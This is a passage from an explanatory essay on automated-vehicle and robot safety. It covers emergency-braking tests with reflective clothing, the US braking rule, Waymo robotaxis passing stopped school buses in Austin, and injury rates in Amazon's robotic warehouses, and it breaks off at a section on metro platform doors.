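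Reflective material also gives drivers more time. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) relays German police advice that drivers often notice a person in dark clothes from only 25 metres, one in light clothes from about 40 metres, and reflective material from up to 140 metres. By the American formula for stopping sight distance, a driver at 25 mph needs about 46 metres to react and stop, so both dark and light clothes can leave too little room. A driver with 140 metres could stop from about 52 mph.

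### Three cars and four outfits

Earlier research by IIHS, the insurer-funded safety institute, found that automatic emergency braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness. Kidd and Spivey of IIHS wanted to know whether measures that make pedestrians easier for drivers to see would also help these systems.

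They tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes.

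The crosswalk had either no street lighting, 10 lux of it, or 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends for crosswalks. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.) The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs that combined high beams with a dummy in black and no street lighting.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports the average percentage by which each car reduced its speed before reaching the dummy. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time.

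| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |
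| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | Not tested |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, although both slowed for plain black clothes in at least some conditions. The Subaru hit the dummy once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux, and the car had already slowed by more than 80%.

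The comparison between outfits is more informative than the collision percentages themselves, because the car, the road and the dummy stayed the same. The percentages don't estimate how often these cars hit people on real roads, since Kidd and Spivey chose difficult conditions and stopped testing a condition early if a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly came almost to a stop.

#### When more light seemed to make braking worse

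Some of the results are odd. When the dummy wore white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed under 10 lux but only 62% under 20 lux. The Mazda's speed reduction with white clothes also fell slightly as the light increased, from 38% to 32%. Under 20 lux, the Mazda slowed less for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, although the jacket had helped in dimmer light.

IIHS's news release highlights these results, but Kidd and Spivey's paper concludes there was no evidence that brighter street lighting made braking worse. That caution seems right, because the Honda's 55 runs covered 13 combinations of clothing and lighting, or about four runs each. If a car stops completely in three runs and doesn't brake in the fourth, its average falls from 100% to 75%, so one or two bad runs could account for most of the Honda's drop. The failure with reflective strips is less likely to be due to chance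 because it happened with two cars at all three light levels.

#### What caused the failures

Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips kept two of the systems from working well. They suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate objects instead of parts of one human body. If so, the strips made a person harder for the software to recognize, even though they help a driver recognize one from a few moving points. Radar did not solve the problem, since two of the three cars had it and only the Subaru performed well.

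The study also tested only three car models, with one adult dummy at one speed. Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether a brighter background would make the body's outline easier to detect.

### Real workwear and school bags

ADAC, the German automobile club, tested the automatic emergency braking systems of six new cars in the dark and published the results in October 2026. The cars were a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster, an Opel Astra and a Mercedes CLA. All six detected an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest and avoided hitting it. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that almost all the systems reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear.

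The results for children were similar. Every car detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. WinFuture reports that only the Mercedes avoided a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

Reflective material alone can't explain the failures, because all the cars coped with the vest. ADAC suspects the software that classifies what the sensors detect, rather than the sensors. This fits Kidd and Spivey's idea that the pattern on the body matters, but neither test establishes the cause.

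Hesse adds that ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each car, so the results don't rank the six cars fairly. This matters less when comparing how the same car responded to different clothes. More seriously, the weakness occurs with clothing that road workers, rescue crews and schoolchildren wear, and it was still present in new cars almost two years after the American test.

### New clothes, brighter streets or better braking

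#### Clothes

The first possible remedy is to design clothing that AEB systems recognise more easily. Kidd and Spivey's results offer designers little guidance, because the best outfit varied with the car and the lighting, and pedestrians can't know which car will approach. Under 10 lux, the Honda did best with white clothes and the Mazda with the reflective jacket. Under 20 lux, the Honda still did best with white, but the Mazda did best with black. With low beams and no street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any of the outfits.

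Removing the strips could also make pedestrians less safe, because drivers would notice pedestrians later. Suppose, as a made-up example, that drivers fail to react in time to 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes but only 2 of every 1,000 with reflective strips. If AEB then saves 5 of those 10 and neither of those 2, cars hit 5 pedestrians in dark clothes and 2 with strips, so the strips still make pedestrians safer even though they stop AEB from working.

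With these figures, dark clothes would become the safer choice only if AEB saved more than 80% of the pedestrians whom drivers had missed. The Honda and Mazda fell well short of that on an unlit road with low beams. But if carmakers improve their systems only for dummies in dark clothes, the advantage of wearing reflective strips could shrink or reverse.

The average also combines attentive and distracted drivers. A driver looking at a phone won't see the strips, so AEB may be the pedestrian's only protection. Kidd and Spivey's findings are therefore worrying even if reflective clothing reduces risk overall. ADAC strongly advises pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing because it judges that the benefit of being visible to human drivers clearly outweighs the risk that AEB will fail.

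Changing the clothes would also shift risk and cost to bystanders, who would have to buy new ones because of a defect in someone else's car. Even ordinary safety advice can provoke this objection. road.cc's *Cyclists’ hi-vis clothing invisible to some car brands’ automated emergency braking systems* reports that Police Scotland was accused of victim blaming in 2023 after a chief inspector urged pedestrians to wear reflective or fluorescent clothing, following six deaths in 13 days.

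#### Light

The case for better street lighting is stronger because it also helps drivers. When the dummy wore black, raising the light from zero to 20 lux increased the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 39% and the Mazda's from 30% to 84%. But neither car slowed for the dummy in reflective strips at any light level tested, and lighting a crosswalk doesn't help someone who crosses elsewhere.

High beams have better coverage because they travel with the car. A larger analysis, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024), covered 5,894 test runs with 212 vehicles. It found that AEB systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than with high beams or in daylight. But in the clothing test, the researchers used high beams only with the dummy in black, so nobody knows whether high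 beams would have helped the Honda and Mazda detect the strips.

#### The braking system

The Subaru's performance is the best argument for changing the model. It faced the same dummy, clothes and lighting as the other two cars, and it stopped in all but one run. Carmakers could therefore already sell a system that coped with reflective clothing in these conditions. The Mercedes provides similar evidence for a child in reflective clothes.

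Kidd and Spivey did not measure how often the Subaru brakes for reflective posts, signs or other harmless objects. A dummy crossed in front of the car in every run, so a system that braked for almost anything would have scored well. Unnecessary braking is also dangerous, especially with another car close behind, so a fair comparison of AEB systems would include harmless objects and count false alarms as well as missed pedestrians.

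Even so, a better braking system could help protect pedestrians whatever they wear and wherever the car goes, and its manufacturer would do the work. ADAC expects carmakers could fix many of the failures with software updates, including in cars they have already sold, but Kidd and Spivey think some systems may need better hardware. If they are right, some cars will keep the weakness until their owners replace them.

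### What the ratings left out

Before 2024, IIHS rated pedestrian AEB separately for day and night. For night performance, it gave the Subaru its highest rating, "superior", and the Honda "advanced". It had not rated the Mazda. The test dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, so the ratings did not measure how the Honda would respond to a reflective jacket or strips.

Carmakers have an incentive to design their systems around the official test. Testing organisations specify how a dummy must look to cameras and other sensors so that it resembles a person. Kidd and Spivey warn that these specifications may encourage software that works well only for a narrow range of appearances, and they recommend adding more kinds of clothing to the tests. Their proposal makes sense because it changes the test without requiring pedestrians to change their clothes. It also resembles training image-recognition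 networks on pictures that don't let them rely on texture.

The main rating programmes have changed in other ways. IIHS now emphasises performance at night, and its 2025 release reported that carmakers were already working on the problem in response. In October, IIHS (2026) extended its pedestrian ratings to cargo vans and work pickups. Many were rated only "marginal" or "poor", but two electric delivery vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, were rated "good". Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, has tested AEB at night for years, but WinFuture reports that it still doesn't vary the dummies' clothing.

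A car with AEB also doesn't necessarily brake well for pedestrians. The Honda and Mazda in the clothing test both had it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced in December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

### The American rule and its deadline

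A federal rule would add minimum performance requirements. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It applies to new passenger cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

- **Other vehicles:** The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph.
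- **Pedestrians:** The car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and must brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph.

NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, while small manufacturers and companies that modify new vehicles have until 2030.

The car industry has opposed the rule. John Bozzella, head of the trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said it would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. The alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

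On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 vehicle models still had difficulty avoiding collisions at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence about false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The postponement is not final, so the 2029 and 2030 deadlines still apply.

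Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy automated vehicles faster, since those vehicles also rely on automatic braking.

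The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers can meet the deadline, because a car can have AEB and still fail in the dark. But poor results in low light show why a performance requirement is needed, and a later deadline reduces the pressure to improve. Whichever date applies, a requirement to detect pedestrians in darkness will do little to expose the problem with reflective strips unless some of the dummies in compliance tests wear them.

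## School buses and Waymo in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, the driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an ordinary two-way road, traffic in both directions must then wait, because a child may step out from behind the bus.

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. None of these violations is known to have hurt anyone. Waymo changed its software but refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running, and the violations continued.

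### The fault and the November fix

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has video of violations from the first week of classes in August 2025, but nobody noticed them at the time. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had not reported any. Staff reviewed the footage only after a similar incident in Atlanta.

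NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta incident of 22 September. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

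Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The car had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so the software had detected it, and brighter lights on the bus would not have corrected the fault.

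Waymo installed a fix on its cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus with its signals on.

### The request to stop at school times

On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. In one of these, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

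The five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district believed. Waymo was still updating its fleet until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software, in which case Waymo had reassured the district too early.

Four days later, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo did not stop. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told reporters that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, 2025, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*). Republic World (2025), drawing on Reuters, reported that Waymo did not explain its refusal and that another violation occurred on 1 December, two weeks after every affected car had received the fix.

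Waymo filed a formal recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall took no cars off the road because Waymo had already updated them all. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, had told NPR that the company would keep analysing its cars' performance and making necessary fixes (Michigan Public, 2025).

The fault described in the recall can't account for every violation, so Waymo's cars probably had at least one other problem with school buses. Waymo says the fault first appeared with the August release, and dates the first known case to 22 September. But Austin recorded violations in August, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations Austin had already documented.

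To help Waymo's engineers, the district also held a half-day event where it supplied buses and lights for data collection. Recordings of buses are most useful if a car has trouble recognising buses or their lights, and would help less if the car recognises the bus but then moves out of its way.

By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating at school times.

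### The morning of 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. In March, it published a preliminary account of one violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between opposing traffic.

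1. The bus was in the right westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane. It was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
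5. A fourth car passed in the right eastbound lane.
6. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. There was no crash.

#### The machine, the assistant and the other drivers

The five drivers broke the law without any instruction from Waymo. The first four passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting. The fifth may have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was safe to go, but the NTSB has not said so.

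The assistant's mistake is the easiest to identify, because the correct answer was yes, but the reason for it is unknown. A still image can catch a flashing light between flashes, and the view from the car may have been poor. The question also had two parts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so someone in a hurry could have misread it. The NTSB has not confirmed any of these explanations.

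The software's role in the failure is less obvious. Stopping and requesting help was better than driving past the bus. But the software failed to determine on its own, in good light, whether the signals were on. It then let the car leave because of one wrong answer, although the stop arms were still out.

This is a different failure from the one in the recall. The November fix was meant to make a car keep waiting for a bus with active signals, but that doesn't help if an assistant tells the car there are no active signals.

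*Remote assistance* means information or advice that a person somewhere else gives to a driverless vehicle. It is part of the car's environment, because the assistant, the screen and the wording of the question all affect how well the software performs. But Waymo controls this part of the environment, and it does not control Austin's school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the system under investigation to include anything on or off the vehicle that helps it drive. That is a sensible boundary for deciding who is responsible, because otherwise a company could describe a bad instruction from its own assistant as somebody else's error.

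NHTSA had sent that request on 3 December, almost six weeks before an assistant sent a car past a bus on East Oltorf Street. The agency asked what criteria the car or an assistant used to decide whether the car could pass a stopped bus, and how Waymo designed changes to the assistants' interface. It had thus already identified remote assistance as a possible weakness.

The NTSB is also looking at a violation two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and at one on 25 March, reported in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

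### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three-quarters of the fleet Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

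Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny said in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the federal filing, that it could not check this claim.

Both statements can be true. If most of the incidents happened between late November and March, the first fix was inadequate, but later changes may have worked. Waymo's claim is still limited, because it leaves out any violation that nobody found and ticketed. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

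NHTSA's statement shows that the November update did not end the problem. But the period after the update is much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could fall there even if they had become less frequent. Outsiders can't calculate whether the rate rose or fell because the total is confidential in the filing.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a result from its query, which is not itself a finding that Waymo's remedy failed. The agency could still seek a new or wider recall.

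### 6,700 citations and no denominator

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations in the same school year, compared with Waymo's 24 violations. These totals don't show which group is more likely to pass a stopped bus, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis.

To compare how likely Waymo's cars and human drivers are to pass a stopped school bus, researchers need to know how many times each group met one. If the two totals covered the same period and the cameras caught both groups equally well, Waymo's cars would account for 24 of 6,724 violations, or about 1 in 280. If they also accounted for 1 in 280 of all encounters with stopped buses, they would be as likely as human drivers to pass one.

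The result depends heavily on Waymo's share of encounters. If its cars made up 1 in 100, their violation rate would be about 65% lower than the human rate, but if they made up 1 in 1,000, it would be about 3.6 times the human rate. The totals are compatible with both shares.

Miles driven would be a poor substitute for the number of encounters with stopped school buses. A robotaxi that carries people home from bars at midnight can drive a long way without meeting a school bus, while a parent on the morning school run may meet several in a few miles. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Researchers would need the same figure for human drivers to compare the two.

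The totals aren't fully comparable either. The 24 are violations through mid-January only, while the 6,700 are citations. The Waymo totals also vary. Reuters reported 19 in November, and Education Week reported 23 for Austin in January. The federal filing lists eight citations from the district.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, but that incident can't be used to estimate the missing rate. The NTSB chose it because a Waymo car was involved, and a fair sample would also include stops where every driver waited.

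A good comparison with human drivers would help show whether Waymo's cars increase or reduce the danger around school buses, but it would not excuse the violations. Waymo's own safety board looked at how often people pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

Waymo's violations should also be easier to correct. The district has to deter thousands of drivers separately, whereas Waymo can send the same update to its entire fleet. But a faulty update also reaches the entire fleet, as happened with the August release.

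### Changes to the car, the bus and the timetable

The two known failures need different remedies. This table gives a judgement of what each proposal could have done about them.

| Change | Car moves to avoid blocking the bus | Assistant wrongly answers "No" | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better driving software | Could prevent it | Could prevent it | Waymo |
| Stricter remote assistance | Little effect | Could prevent it | Waymo, and people delayed by longer stops |
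| Uniform bus lights | Little effect | Might help | School districts and taxpayers |
| Digital signal from the bus | Little effect without new software | Could prevent it on equipped buses | School districts, unless Waymo or the state pays |
| No robotaxis at school times | Would prevent it during those hours | Would prevent it during those hours | Waymo and its passengers |

Fixing the software gives the best coverage, because the fix applies in every city and to every kind of bus. One possible rule would have the car stay stopped whenever it detects an extended stop arm, even if an assistant tells it to go. The rule would need an exception for a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out, but the car could ask for a more careful review in such cases.

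Remote assistance needs a similar rule, because an assistant who wrongly answers "Yes" makes the car wait longer than necessary, but one who wrongly answers "No" may cause it to hit a child. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 200 cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. But a poor image could mislead them both, so a second opinion would help less than that unless Waymo also gave them better video. These reviews would delay traffic, but school buses don't usually stop for long.

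#### Lights and digital signals

Uniform lights might make buses easier for cameras to recognise, as uniformity does for traffic signals, and could also help human drivers. But no evidence so far shows that differences between buses caused the Austin violations. The bus in the 12 January incident was a 2025 model with strobing lights and two stop arms. Replacing the lights on thousands of older buses would be hard to justify while that cause is unproven.

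A digital signal is more promising. A small radio on the bus could broadcast that the stop arm was out, so the Waymo car would not have needed to check with an assistant. But a car would still need to recognise buses that had no radio or a broken one, and its software must never treat a missing signal as permission to pass. The signal also wouldn't correct software that detects the stop arm but prioritises clearing the road. School districts would have to install and maintain the radios, and robotaxi companies would be the main beneficiaries unless ordinary cars could also receive the signal and warn their drivers.

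#### Limiting hours or places

Excluding the cars at school times changes the surroundings they encounter without changing the bus or the software. It works like a no-go zone for a robot vacuum, but is defined by hours instead of a boundary on a map. NHTSA's definition of the operating domain explicitly includes time-of-day restrictions.

The restriction Austin asked for covered 8 hours and 10 minutes of every school day, which adds up to about 24% of the hours in a week. Waymo would lose fares, and passengers would lose a service when many people travel to and from work. Some would instead drive or take a taxi with a human driver, and human drivers also pass school buses. Because Waymo has a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, the restriction could increase injuries elsewhere on the road. A narrower version would keep the cars off streets with bus stops when a bus was due,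 but school buses run late and change their routes.

Waymo has accepted a restriction of this kind for a different fault. In 2026, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, so it can evidently limit its service when it considers the danger serious enough.

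In Austin, by contrast, Waymo thought it already had a remedy. That was a reasonable argument against pausing service on 20 November, three days after the update had reached the last cars. It was much weaker after the violation on 1 December, and weaker still by mid-January. A temporary pause at school times, at least on streets with bus stops, therefore seems justified. Its effect on injuries elsewhere is uncertain, but the district had repeated evidence of danger to children, who had no part in the decision to deploy the cars.

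A pause would also have given Waymo a strong reason to finish the repair, because it would have lost fares every school day. The fines gave the company almost no incentive to do so. Bot Mutiny reports that the tickets were $300 each, so 24 would cost $7,200.

#### Bus drivers on the lookout

Atlanta's school district responded partly by urging its bus drivers to use extra caution around Waymo's cars, according to Education Week. For example, a driver might keep the doors closed until a nearby Waymo car had clearly stopped, or watch the car while children crossed.

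The advice is sensible for a district that can't change the cars, but it also clearly transfers risk to bus drivers, who neither chose nor operate the robotaxis and already have to watch the children, the mirrors and the rest of the traffic. If a Waymo car passed the bus and hit a child, people might ask why the bus driver had not been more careful.

It is also a weak safeguard. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the Waymo violations that the district later found on video. They may have been watching the children, as they should. Even a driver who sees a Waymo car stop can't be sure it will stay stopped, since on 12 January the car stopped and then drove on.

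## Warehouses, driverless metros and city streets

Austin's school district wanted to keep robotaxis and school buses apart by restricting the hours when robotaxis could drive. Some warehouses and metros separate people and machines physically. An Amazon warehouse has a floor where robots drive and most workers never go, and many driverless metros have doors along the platform edge. City streets have to stay open to everyone, so proposals for them include having pedestrians cross at predictable places, putting radio beacons on bicycles, and paying for sensors at junctions.

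### A floor for robots only

In an older warehouse, workers walk between the shelves to collect goods. Kiva Systems, an American company that Amazon bought in 2012, brought the shelves to the workers instead. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) describe the system, which they helped to develop, in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*. A low robot drives under a shelving unit about three feet square, lifts it, and carries it to a station at the edge of the floor. A light or laser pointer there shows a worker which product to take, and the robot then carries the shelves away.

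The warehouse floor is a grid. The robots estimate their position from their wheel movements and correct it when a camera reads a coded marker on the floor. They have sensors for obstacles, but they never have to identify pedestrians. Wurman and colleagues credit the "controlled, known environment" with making the robots practical, so the warehouse is a good example of Floridi's enveloping.

People still have to go in sometimes, for example to pick up an item that has fallen off a shelf. Workers used to mark the grid cells where they would be, and the software routed the robots around those cells. Amazon then introduced an electronic vest that signals the wearer's presence, so robots farther away can slow down or change their route. TechCrunch reported that more than 25 sites had the vest. Gregory Moss, who wears one in California, said on Amazon's website that the robots stop if they get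 too close to him.

The vest protects people when barriers can't. According to OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, many robot accidents happen during maintenance, testing and other non-routine work, when someone may be within the robot's reach. Amazon can give a vest to everyone who enters, so almost everyone inside can be covered. If a worker forgets to switch the vest on, the robots' obstacle sensors serve as a backup.

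### Injuries outside the fence

Barriers keep robots from hitting workers, but the robots also change the pace of work. Kiva's system could present a new shelf every six seconds, enough for about 600 picks an hour. At the office-supply company Staples, workers using the robots filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon's quotas were about 100 items an hour in conventional warehouses and up to 400 in those with robots.

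Reveal, an American newsroom, reported those quotas in an investigation of internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Engadget reported that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at sites with robots. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) cautioned that this was only a correlation. Amazon might, for example, have put its robots in the busiest warehouses. The company disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury.

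In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) analyzed annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2020. They classed an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work and non-severe otherwise. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and strains.

To find out whether faster work was responsible, the researchers used a *triple difference* to study busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. In an invented example, strains rise from 10 to 18 at robotic warehouses in a busy period and from 10 to 13 at conventional ones. The robotic warehouses have 5 extra strains, but they may also have hired more beginners, who have more accidents of every kind. If cuts and fractures also rise by 2 more at the robotic warehouses than at the conventional ones, subtracting those 2 leaves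 3 extra strains that a general rise in accidents doesn't explain.

The real data showed such a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic warehouses, which is decent evidence that the pace of work was partly to blame, though overtime could have a similar effect. Workers' online posts also suggest this. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that people at robotic sites found the work less physically exhausting but more repetitive, with pick rates sometimes two to three times higher.

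#### Did the danger fall?

Whether robotic warehouses reduce overall harm depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. By the study's percentages, a robotic warehouse would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. Overall harm would still fall if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one. A broken leg seems likely to be at least twice as bad as a mild sprain, but less likely to be twice as bad as a strained back that hurts for years.

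The same distinction helps explain why other comparisons disagree. Reveal counted injuries that led to days off or job restrictions, according to its article in the AI Incident Database, so its "serious" injuries include many that Ravindran and colleagues call non-severe. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon warehouse injury rates rose 20% in 2021* describes a later report with a similar definition. Amazon's figures for 2022, reported in Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023), favour the robots.

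| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Missed work or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Washington Examiner | 2021 | Missed work or light duties | Almost 30% higher |
| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |
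| Amazon, in Retail Brew | 2022 | Missed work | 18% lower |

Amazon's figure for all recordable injuries is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Robotic sites may have become safer by 2022, but a simple comparison can mislead if, for instance, the sites without robots handle heavier goods.

#### Amazon's reply

The dispute over pace reached the US Senate. In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff accused Amazon of accepting injuries for the sake of speed. The report cited an internal Amazon study of workers who picked items from robotic shelves. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the study found that back injuries became more likely as workers picked more items, and set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift. If each pick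 counts as one movement, a worker picking 400 items an hour would reach the limit in less than five hours.

Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts". It pointed out that between 2019 and 2023 its deliveries got faster while its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 75%. A judge in Washington state had also ruled that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous. On the internal study, Amazon replied that it had tested forced breaks and found them ineffective. But the Senate staff had complained that Amazon kept using short breaks instead of imposing the limit, and a failed trial of breaks doesn't show that a limit would fail.

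The argument about delivery speed is also weaker than it looks. Amazon says it delivers faster because it keeps goods closer to customers, not because it pushes workers harder. If so, the falling injury rate is little evidence of what happens when workers have to pick faster.

The improvement itself may be substantial. Amazon's figures for 2025 show that recordable injuries in its US warehousing operations fell by 39% over six years, and injuries causing missed work fell by 79%. But a company can reduce missed work by moving injured people to lighter tasks. The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon workers had injuries leading to such a transfer, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon responded that reporting categories are subjective. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the union coalition Strategic Organizing Center, reports that Amazon's overall injury rate in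 2024 was still more than 80% above its 2025 goal.

The danger in these warehouses therefore seems to have partly fallen and partly changed form. In 2015, OSHA had already recommended giving workers extra rest breaks or rotating them between tasks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey. Amazon could do both without changing the robots, or it could make the robots bring shelves more slowly.

### Doors between passengers and trains

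Metro drivers watch for people on the track as they enter a station. A driverless line can replace this watch in two ways.

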